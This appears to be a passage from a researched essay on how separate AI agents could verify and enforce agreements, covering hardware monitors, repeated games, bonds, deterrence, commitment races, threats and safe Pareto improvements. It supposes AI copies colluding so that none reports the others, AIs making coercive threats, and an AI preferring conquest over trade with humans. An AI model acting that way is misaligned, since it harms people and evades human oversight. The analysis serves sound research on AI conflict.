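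Some of the methods that countries could use soonest might not work between AIs. Whistleblower programmes, for example, need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists them among 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, along with search warrants and reviews of training code. But whistleblower programmes depend on the chance that someone inside a project will object to it. If B consists of many copies with the same values, perhaps none of them would ever want to report the others.

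The technical methods are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are still in research and development. They include meters that count a chip's operations, proofs of how a model was trained, and hardware off-switches.

### Who checks the checking tools?

If A relies on a chip to report what B is running, somebody has to check the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of making sure nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several, with help from neutral third-party verifiers.

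Software has the same problem. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out that you can't know what a program will do from reading its source code unless you also trust the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the machine. The compiler is itself a program that another compiler had to translate. Comparing the results from two compilers can help, unless the same person has tampered with both.

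Rival countries have sometimes solved this kind of problem by inspecting each other's monitoring equipment. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The country being observed could examine the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own for the other side to use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and suggests that rivals could work together on tools for verifying AI agreements. It also warns that a participant in a joint project could put a backdoor into whatever the partners build. For highly sensitive work, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where one side could run tests on the other's data and learn only the results.

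Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a monitoring device with no processor that both sides have to trust. It would sit between a data centre and the outside world and send an inspector fingerprints of the data going in and out. The inspector could later choose fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding a false record.

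Each side would watch the other's processors through optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre between two paths. This would let the operator confirm that the inspector was receiving only fingerprints, and let the inspector confirm that the operator hadn't changed them. When the device needed a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two so that neither side controlled the result. Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet tested a physical version, and the device can't detect a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about.

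In this design, trust rests mainly on how light behaves in glass, which each side can test for itself. This still assumes that neither side knows relevant physics that the other doesn't. That may be reasonable for two agents of similar ability, but an agent facing a much more intelligent one couldn't be sure that it fully understood its own instruments. It might want a neutral expert to check them. But if the two parties together control everything, no neutral expert exists unless they build one together, and then each has to check it.

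## Can an agreement between separate agents enforce itself?

A can watch what B does even if it can't be certain what B is running. If B cheats, A can stop cooperating, or it can hold something that B will lose by cheating. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it. Such an agreement leaves the parties separate and doesn't require either to know what the other is running.

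### How much does the future have to matter?

The simplest self-enforcing agreement relies on repetition. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 5 for temptation (*T*), 3 for reward (*R*) and 1 for punishment (*P*). Each uses a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever.

Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Impatience and any chance that the game will end both lower δ. In the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, two construction firms bid for public contracts, and δ is the probability that the city will offer another contract.

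If B always cooperates, it gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the usual payoffs, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation rises from 5 to 101, the threshold becomes 98/100, or 0.98.

The formula assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an exception: "A nuclear war is fought only once." If B can destroy A in one attack and take everything A owns, B gets *T* now and at least *R* in every later round, which is better for B than cooperating at any value of δ. Patience may even make an attack more attractive, because a patient B gives more weight to the later rounds, in which it owns everything.

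### Would the victim get a second round?

Whether one superintelligent agent could destroy another in a single blow depends on the balance between attack and defence, which nobody knows. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider what might happen if a civilisation from Earth met an alien one. Each could keep the territory it already occupied if neither could threaten the other's, but they found the result hard to predict if invasion was possible.

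Distance makes a decisive strike harder, since an attacker would have to hit many star systems before any of them could respond. But it also delays punishment. If B cheats for *n* rounds before A's response takes effect, the condition becomes δ<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). Suppose A and B are 50 light-years apart and each round lasts a year. A sees the betrayal after 50 years, and its response takes another 50 to arrive, so *n* is 100. To meet the condition, B must value each year at least 99.3% as much as the year before. If the temptation payoff *T* is 101, that rises to at least 99.98%.

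Hidden reserves can also help either the attacker or the defender. A secret fleet might let B win with one strike, but if A has one, it might let A survive that strike, as missile submarines do for nuclear powers. A's fleet deters B only if B believes it exists.

The parties may not know how patient their opponents are, either. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) works out when grim trigger can still support full cooperation in this case. For example, suppose B's δ is 0.6 and A is either patient enough to play grim trigger or so impatient that it always defects. With the usual payoffs, B should risk cooperating in the first round only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to be patient. If B's δ is 0.9, a 6% chance is enough.

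Grim trigger has another weakness, which *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyses for countries. After a betrayal, both sides would do better to forgive and start again than to punish each other forever. If they can talk, they will probably forgive, and a party that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the agreement.

Barrett's alternative is a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a party that has defected must cooperate while the other defects, after which both return to cooperation. In the game above, the victim gets 5 during the punishment, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive. The cheat gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which deters cheating if δ is at least two-thirds, compared with one-half under grim trigger.

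### Hostages and bonds

The parties can also directly reduce the gain from cheating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling recalled that ancient peoples exchanged hostages. A modern equivalent is a bond, money that a party forfeits if it breaks the deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bond of 3 would deter a party from cheating just as a guardian's penalty of 3 would.

However, it matters who holds the bond. If A and B give each other 3 units of money, a defector loses its own 3 but keeps the other's, so it still ends up with 5. The economist Oliver Williamson, who studied how companies use hostages in business, pointed out in 1983 that a good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. The paperclip AI could store paperclips where the thumbtack AI can destroy them, and the thumbtack AI could do the same with thumbtacks. Each would gain little more than scrap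 metal by keeping the other's stock. But whoever holds a hostage can threaten to destroy it unless the owner makes further concessions.

A neutral trustee could hold the bonds instead. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a treaty in which countries pay into a common fund, which pays refunds to members that cut their emissions. This gives countries a reason to join, comply and stay. The trustee must be honest and safe from robbery, which is hard to guarantee if the parties are the two strongest powers.

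The size of the hostage is a bigger problem. With a temptation of 101, the hostage must be worth more than 98, and if a betrayal would win everything, no hostage may be large enough. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe this problem for the United States. They ask how the country could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those rivals don't attack first. One method is "tying hands", which means making a promise that the country would be harmed by breaking, for example by staking its reputation on it. The harm would have to exceed what even a very aggressive United States could gain by dominating everyone else. If AI makes a country vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous today may also become trivial.

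Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change along with its leaders or its power, so even a sincere promise may reassure nobody. They expect restraint to be easier to achieve if rivals are unsure that AI could bring such dominance, or think that it would be temporary, because the promise then has less fear to overcome.

### Assets that need both parties

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make later aggression difficult or impossible. Two agents can remove an option by building an asset that works only while both consent. Suppose A and B build a power plant that gives each of them 3 points per round but needs a new code from both every round. B withholds its code if A defects. A now gets 3 + 3 = 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Seizing the plant gains A nothing, because the plant would still need B's code.

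This works only if neither party can break the lock, steal the other's code or build its own plant. The parties share control, but each can use its veto to demand better terms. If one party withholds its code for an unrelated reason, both lose.

Researchers have proposed similar devices for AI systems and chips. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, usually on a network that no single party controls. They can transfer digital money easily, but they can't check the state of a building or make somebody repair it. Users may also get around a commitment device. If the device works by changing an AI agent so that it will take a particular action, the user can shut the agent down.

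*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The chips would enforce agreed rules without revealing what each state was using them for. This could work for parties that depend on the same chips, but a party that could secretly make its own chips would escape the rules.

### Small steps

A large exchange is less dangerous if the parties split it up. Suppose A and B each own 100 star systems, and each system is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other party. If A hands over all of its systems first, B can keep all 200. If they swap one system each at a time, an honest party gains 1 from every swap, while a party that cheats gains 2 once. Honesty is the better choice as long as each party values gains from the next swap at least half as much as gains from the current one.

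If two agents know which swap will be the last, both have a reason to cheat on it. Because each expects the other to cheat then, both also have a reason to cheat on the swap before, and so on back to the first. They can avoid this by leaving the number of swaps open or by trading something that doesn't run out, such as energy or new discoveries.

Peter Salib, who co-wrote the paper that modelled humans and AI systems with the Prisoner's Dilemma, proposes ordinary trade as a way out of it. He told Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that humans might give an AI time on their computers in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. Neither side could gain much by breaking such a small contract, and both could trade again the next day. War would end the trading, so each side would also lose the value of all future deals.

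Salib's small contracts still rely on courts, which would survive one broken deal. Filan suggested that reputation might be enough. Salib replied that reputation can support trade without law, but mostly in small, close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. A handful of superintelligent parties might form such a community. Salib also limits his argument to AIs in a middle range of power, since an AI with nothing to fear from humans could prefer conquest if trade with them were worth too little.

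In the disarmament method that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. The steps must be ordered so that neither player ever gains by stopping. Finding out whether such an order exists is computationally hard in general, but the players can always reach cooperation if they can also rule out randomised moves.

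The last steps of disarmament may be the most dangerous. If A and B each have 1,000 warheads, ten more hidden by B hardly matter, but those ten could be decisive once both sides have declared zero. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working because a violation needs too few resources, and a disarmament deal could reach that point by reducing arsenals as planned.

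Some stakes are also hard to hand over gradually. Goldstein points out that a strategically valuable territory such as the Golan Heights gives its holder an advantage in the next dispute, so a deal over it changes the balance of power. Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often manage a gradual shift in power by bargaining, but that a sudden shift is more dangerous. Two AIs could therefore benefit from dividing a transfer into steps too small to give either a decisive lead.

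### Mutual deterrence

With deterrence, each party controls its own means of punishment, so the parties don't need a shared device. Suppose A and B each own 100 star systems and value every system equally. If A attacks, it either destroys all of B's weapons and ends up with 200 systems, or fails and loses everything to B's retaliation. If the attack succeeds with probability *s*, A can expect 200*s* systems from attacking, compared with the 100 it already has, so deterrence works if *s* is below one-half.

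If A owns 150 systems and B owns 50, A should attack only if its chance of success is above three-quarters, while B needs only a chance above one-quarter. B is harder to deter because it has less to lose. Diminishing returns from owning more systems would make both more cautious.

Deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack, a way to tell who attacked, and a victim that would retaliate. An AI that cares only about paperclips might gain nothing from retaliating after losing its factories. It could bind itself to retaliate anyway, but such commitments can start conflicts.

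*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of war might be enough to enforce a treaty against building superintelligence. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, had called for countries to be willing to bomb data centres that broke such a ban. *The Manhattan Trap* instead treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so rational states would need little enforcement.

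Goldstein gives payoffs for a game of this kind, in which two sides choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does best by limiting the war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, so trust can replace punishment in this game. The two sides also need to recognise the same limits. Human armies have used coastlines and bans on particular weapons, but Goldstein worries that AIs and humans may not share such obvious boundaries. Two superintelligent agents that can talk freely could at least write their limits down.

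But a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma only if winning it isn't too attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines under which agreements defecting first would least increase a state's chance of winning. Suppose an agreement gives each of two states half the benefits, while a race carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If defecting first gives a state a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the benefits, so it should defect. If the agreement keeps the defector's lead so small that its chance of winning is only 55%, the state can expect 0.44 and should stay in the agreement.

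### An agent with one job

The parties could also build a joint agent to carry out a single treaty, while remaining separate and keeping the rest of their resources. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might solve commitment problems by designing AI systems around a compromise and giving them enough military power to enforce it. They give the example of a system that preserves a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

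The joint agent might not need to be stronger than either party. In an earlier example, A and B disputed a prize that yields 1 unit of income a year. B attacked because A would soon be stronger and couldn't commit to sharing the income. Suppose instead that the joint agent collects the income and pays B 0.4 units a year. This is worth 4 to B, as much as B can expect from fighting now. A gets the other 0.6 units a year, worth 6.

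From next year, A would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war. If fighting reduces A's payoff by 1 unit, attacking would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so A would still attack. But if the agent would fight on B's side and reduce A's chance to 0.7, attacking would be worth only 6, and A would gain nothing by breaking the treaty.

The agent would also have to stay loyal to the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing many copies of its goals and using error correction to keep them intact. Several versions with different experiences could vote on each decision, or the agent could consult a fresh copy of its original self in difficult cases. The parties could allow changes to the treaty only when all of them agreed, so that no single party controlled the agent.

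An agent with a narrow job may still need broad powers. To enforce a weapons ban, it has to find secret weapons, which could mean watching every laboratory and factory. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so their dominant institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning more capable systems. A treaty agent would have the same difficulty if the parties kept improving and it didn't.

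*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could carry out agreements with complicated conditions, including conditions for cases that an ordinary contract leaves open. It warns that the same ability could leave no way out of a bad decision when the stakes are high.

### Treaties between states

Countries already make agreements that no higher power can enforce. In Barrett's model, each country chooses whether to contribute to something that benefits all of them, such as cleaner air. Suppose a country that contributes gives up 4 units of benefit, and every country, including the contributor, gains 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma that can have any number of players.

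If two countries have a Getting-Even agreement and one cheats, the victim gets 3 by punishing while the cheat makes amends. Forgiving would give the victim 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so it prefers to punish. With three countries, each of the two victims would still get 3 from punishing, but 9 − 4 = 5 from forgiving. They would forgive, so the threat to punish isn't credible and full cooperation fails.

As many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation if cooperating has a cost of 149 for each country and gives every country a benefit of 1, but then each country's net gain is only 1. Barrett concluded that large groups can fully enforce an agreement of this kind only when they gain little from it.

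Making promises unbreakable doesn't solve this. Barrett also assumed that every country keeps any treaty it signs, but is free not to sign. If there are five countries, and each one that signs bears a cost of 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3, only two sign. Those two get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. If all five signed, each would get 11. The same could happen to AIs that can prove they will keep their word, since an AI might still do better by letting others make the deal.

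The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, is a successful example of an agreement that enforces itself. It banned trade in these chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and outsiders. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that the threat to restrict trade was credible because the ban would also stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to carry out the threat. Rich countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

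Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol had an easy start because every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other did. Some economists went further, arguing that such treaties only write down what countries would do anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did more than that.

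The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions, did much worse. The United States refused to ratify it. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could avoid the extra cut by first insisting on a generous new limit or by missing its target again. Other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but this would have changed the price of permits and hurt some of the countries that had complied.

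The lesson for AIs is to choose punishments that help the punishers, or at least do them little harm. A trade ban may not work as well for every problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to the supply of a global public good creates, at best, a coordination game, where countries may do what the agreement requires if they expect the others to, but can also get stuck in a worse outcome.

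### When there are many parties

Parties can also leave punishment to others. Suppose ten parties have a treaty, and every unit that one of them spends on punishing cheats saves each party 0.5 units by deterring future cheating. The group saves 5 units for each unit spent, but the punisher gets back only 0.5 units, so each party would rather let another do the punishing.

*Learning from regulatory failure* reports an experiment in which groups of people managed a shared resource. Almost all groups (96%) agreed on how to conserve it, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the agreement. In the last round of discussions, the groups that coordinated their punishments did better than those with any other arrangement. Only nine groups did this, and they chose to, so they may also have been better at cooperating in other ways.

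News of a betrayal can also help enforce an agreement, since agents who hear of it may stop dealing with the cheat even if it never harmed them. But Conitzer and Oesterheld describe simulations of such a network in which a gradual change in conditions caused a sudden switch from everyone cooperating to nobody cooperating. An arrangement that had worked for thousands of years might therefore collapse with little warning.

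A coalition strong enough to punish a cheat can also rob an honest party. Suppose A, B and C own 100 star systems each. If A and B attack C together, they are certain to win, but the war destroys 60 of the 300 systems, leaving A and B with 120 each if they split the rest equally. C could offer B 40 systems to stay out, giving B 140. A could match that only by accepting 100 for itself, which it already has. C would avoid the war but be left with 60 systems, making it an easier target next time.

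A and B might hold back because, with C gone, neither would have an ally if the other attacked. Each therefore has some reason to protect C, but only if it fears the other more than it wants the extra systems.

An agreement can harm outsiders even when all its members keep it, as price-matching shops harm their customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that better cooperation between AI agents could harm those outside the coalition, such as humans who are less able to use the same tools.

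## Could the power to make commitments cause conflict?

Readable code, bonds and joint agents help because they let a party bind itself to keep a bargain. But a party can also use them to bind itself to a demand before bargaining begins. If two parties commit to incompatible demands, both may end up worse off than if neither could make commitments.

The standard illustration is Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

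| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

A does better by daring if B swerves, and by swerving if B dares. Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this. B's best reply is now to swerve, so A gets 5 and B gets 1.

B could do the same to A, so both have a reason to hurry. Suppose each must decide whether to commit without knowing if the other already has. An agent that waits will swerve if it then finds that the other has committed, and if both wait, both will swerve. By committing, A gets 5 if B has waited and −9 if B has committed. By waiting, A gets 3 if B has waited too and 1 if B has committed. Committing is better if A thinks the chance that B has committed is less than one in six. If each puts the chance that the other has committed at one in ten, both commit and crash.

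The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible one. But if an AI is known to back down, its rival has a reason to make an incompatible demand, so both may prefer unconditional demands.

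### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents make a threat whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. They also give in to credible threats, unless giving in would invite too many more threats. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the ones that commit later.

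Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. Suppose A studies B at length before deciding, while B decides after a moment's thought to dare whatever happens. A learns that B will dare regardless, so A swerves. B gets 5, and A gets 1 despite understanding the situation far better. The same could happen if B committed after A began its study, provided A could predict the commitment.

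Agents like these would benefit as a group from learning about the world and each other before committing. But each can gain by committing early, when it knows least about what to commit to.

Kokotajlo argued that superintelligent agents would weigh the danger of this disaster, but would still commit earlier than was good for them collectively, possibly before they were wise enough to choose well. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among humans, but may be more common among AIs. A human can't decide on a whim to devote a lifetime to revenge, whereas an AI might only have to edit its code. Concern for reputation may also restrain AIs less, if one threat can be devastating enough. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes justified much more work on them.

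One result in economics points the other way. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player sees the first move with even slight noise. If B is already sure what A will do, B dismisses any sign to the contrary as an error, so A can't change B's behaviour by committing to something else. This might protect agents that have to guess at each other's commitments, but not agents that can read each other's exact code. The transparency that lets two FairBots cooperate could therefore also make it more rewarding to commit first.

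### Threats and promises

FairBot's code amounts to a promise to return cooperation. Another program might commit to destroying a rival's factories unless the rival pays. Both commitments are conditional, and an inspector could confirm either by reading the code.

Agent B wants to be able to check agent A's promise, because B can then safely accept a deal that benefits both. But A's threat gives A no leverage unless B knows about it, so B might be better off not looking. If the promise and the threat are in the same file, B can't check one without seeing the other. When the conditions of a promise aren't met, the parties usually just go without a deal, but when a threat doesn't work, the agent that made it has to carry it out.

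In the earlier example, Alice threatens to wipe out Bob's $10,000 savings, at a cost to her of $500, unless he pays her $1,000. If she can bind herself to press the button, the threat is worth making whenever she thinks the chance that Bob will pay is above one-third. If the chance is one-half, Alice expects to gain $250, but half the time Bob loses his savings and she loses $500. Her new ability to make commitments therefore destroys $5,250 on average.

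Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that making commitments more credible could increase the total losses from conflict by emboldening agents to make more threats. This could happen even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate some other causes of war.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Commitments can also prevent some of the wars that private information causes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by proving its strength, but can't do so without also exposing a weak point.

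Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it's weak, but Country 1 doesn't know which. War is therefore worth $60 to a strong Country 2 and $20 to a weak one. If Country 1 offers $60, Country 2 will accept either way, leaving Country 1 with $40. An offer of $20 leaves Country 1 with $80 if Country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth nothing to Country 1 if Country 2 is strong. Country 1 therefore offers $20 when it thinks Country 2 is probably weak, and they fight if Country 2 is actually strong.

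Countries can often prevent this if they are able to prove their strength. Strong countries reveal their armies, so everyone takes secrecy as a sign of weakness. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors who assessed Country 2's army would also learn where to aim a surprise attack, so Country 2 keeps them out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that parties disclose their secrets only to those who have committed to an agreed plan. Country 2 could admit inspectors on condition that Country 1 first committed not to attack the weak point, and to offer $70 if the army proved strong. A strong Country 2 would then get $70 instead of $60, and Country 1 would get $30 instead of nothing. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it.

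They also designed a program that does this, based on ε-grounded FairBot. The program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, so an opponent can gain a little by cheating. When ε is 0.01, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The method assumes that nobody can fake the information they disclose, that the parties can read each other's commitments, and that they share a source of random numbers. They also need a way to check commitments without seeing the secrets too soon, such as having copies of the agents meet in a sealed environment. Clifton doubts that these conditions will always hold. For example, discovering how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations. Early AIs might also be able to start a war before they can build more transparent successors, or might fall dangerously behind their rivals while trying to build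 them.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the countries have to choose a payment. Any amount between $60 and $100 is at least as good for both as a war in which Country 2 is strong, and each could commit itself to a different amount.

### Making a clash less costly

Parties that can't agree on who should win may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, both back their decisions with armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war.

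The countries could agree to leave their armies at home, while telling their representatives to decide as if a clash would still mean war. The payoffs would then be:

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies: score the representatives use | Without armies: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
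| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Whoever would have won the desert still wins it, but if both representatives demand it, each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in sixteen. Leaving the armies at home raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

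Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves neither country worse off no matter how the representatives would have played. The countries don't have to agree on what would have happened otherwise, which is useful when both are overconfident. In the game of Chicken above, if each driver expects 5, no deal can give both what they expect, because their payoffs never add up to more than 6.

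The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that secretly sent an army would easily defeat an unarmed rival. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards from what happened, such as a promise not to make certain moves.

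An older version of the idea is the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. An agent gives itself or its successor an extra goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of its original ones. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. If the paperclip AI adopts this policy, the thumbtack AI can get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening to destroy factories. If the paperclip AI refuses and the thumbtack AI carries out the cloud threat, they lose some computing power but no factories.

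Agents could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result. As with Dai's die roll, this requires some way to make the loser comply.

### Which improvement should they choose?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants, A and B, have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree on a slot, both get 0. Each assistant may submit a program that always demands that assistant's favourite slot, expecting the other's program to read the code and accept. If both do this, no meeting is scheduled and both get 0.

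They could instead submit programs that renegotiate. These make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, such as slot 3, they switch to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players can always find a program of this kind that they don't expect to leave them worse off, provided they are sure that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

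The players may still disagree about which improvement to propose. To reduce this problem, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program would accept. Under similar assumptions, each player can then count on at least the lowest payoff it would get from any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game this minimum is 1, which is better than 0, though a coin flip between the first two slots would give each player 2 on average. The guarantee is much weaker when two parties are dividing a universe, because if one Pareto-optimal outcome gives everything to B, A is guaranteed nothing.

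Not every game has a safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in the game of Chicken above, the drivers can't create one just by agreeing to pay each other. Every outcome except the crash gives them a total of 6, the maximum, so in those outcomes one driver can gain only if the other loses. Making only the crash less bad would change the structure of the game, and the drivers might play it differently.

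The drivers could avoid real crashes with an outsider's help. They agree to both swerve in reality, then play Chicken on paper and use payments to give each driver its payoff from the paper game. If they crash on paper, each should end up with −9 instead of the 3 it got from swerving, so each gives 12 points to an outsider who bought the right to them in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, they crash on paper one time in 36, so the right to these 24 points is worth two-thirds of a point. Selling it raises the drivers' total expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6. This doesn't work for two parties that own everything between them, because there is no outsider to buy the right.

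In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

A less destructive clash may also encourage bigger demands. An AI that would demand 50% if it expected a real war might demand 60% if it expected a simulated one. If it then met a rival that had refused to take part in simulations, its higher demand could cause a real war. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that parties will want evidence that an agent's demands haven't risen. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments about bargaining. Developers who forbid an AI to change its values might also rule out surrogate goals by accident.

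The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments by early AIs or humans could prevent this. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it had run some initial tests of whether current models would make such commitments.

### Refusing to give in

Another remedy is never to give in to threats. If Alice can see in advance that Bob will never pay, she has no reason to commit to pressing the button. Once she had made the threat, Bob might reconsider, since paying $1,000 would save him $10,000. An updateless Bob would still refuse, because he judges the policy from his starting point, before the threat, when a reputation for refusing protects him.

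This works only if Alice learns Bob's policy before she commits. If she has already bound herself because she guessed he would pay, he loses his savings. Kokotajlo also points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as soon as possible, which is another commitment race.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating others until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped that the proposed solution might prevent a disaster if two commitments overlapped only slightly.

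An agent that refuses threats also needs to decide what counts as a threat. In the earlier division of 100 star systems, Nash's solution gave each party 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave A about 33 and B about 67. Suppose A has committed to the first rule and B to the second, and both have committed to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. A holds out for 50 systems and B for about 67, which together exceed the 100 available, so each sees the other as a bully. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that end up in all-out war because they adopted these two rules to protect themselves from bullying.

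Clifton mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky that agents with different standards of fairness accept offers they consider unfair some of the time, but not often enough for the other side to profit from making them. When B demands 67, A could accept with a probability of 74%. B then expects about 49.6 systems, slightly less than the 50 it would get by accepting A's idea of fairness, so it has no reason to exaggerate its demand. If B sincerely insists on 67, the deal fails 26% of the time. This is far better than certain war, but on average it still wastes 26 of the 100 systems.

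Clifton also suggests backup commitments. If the parties' original demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that fails. But a party that expects to do well in the second procedure has less reason to moderate its original demands.

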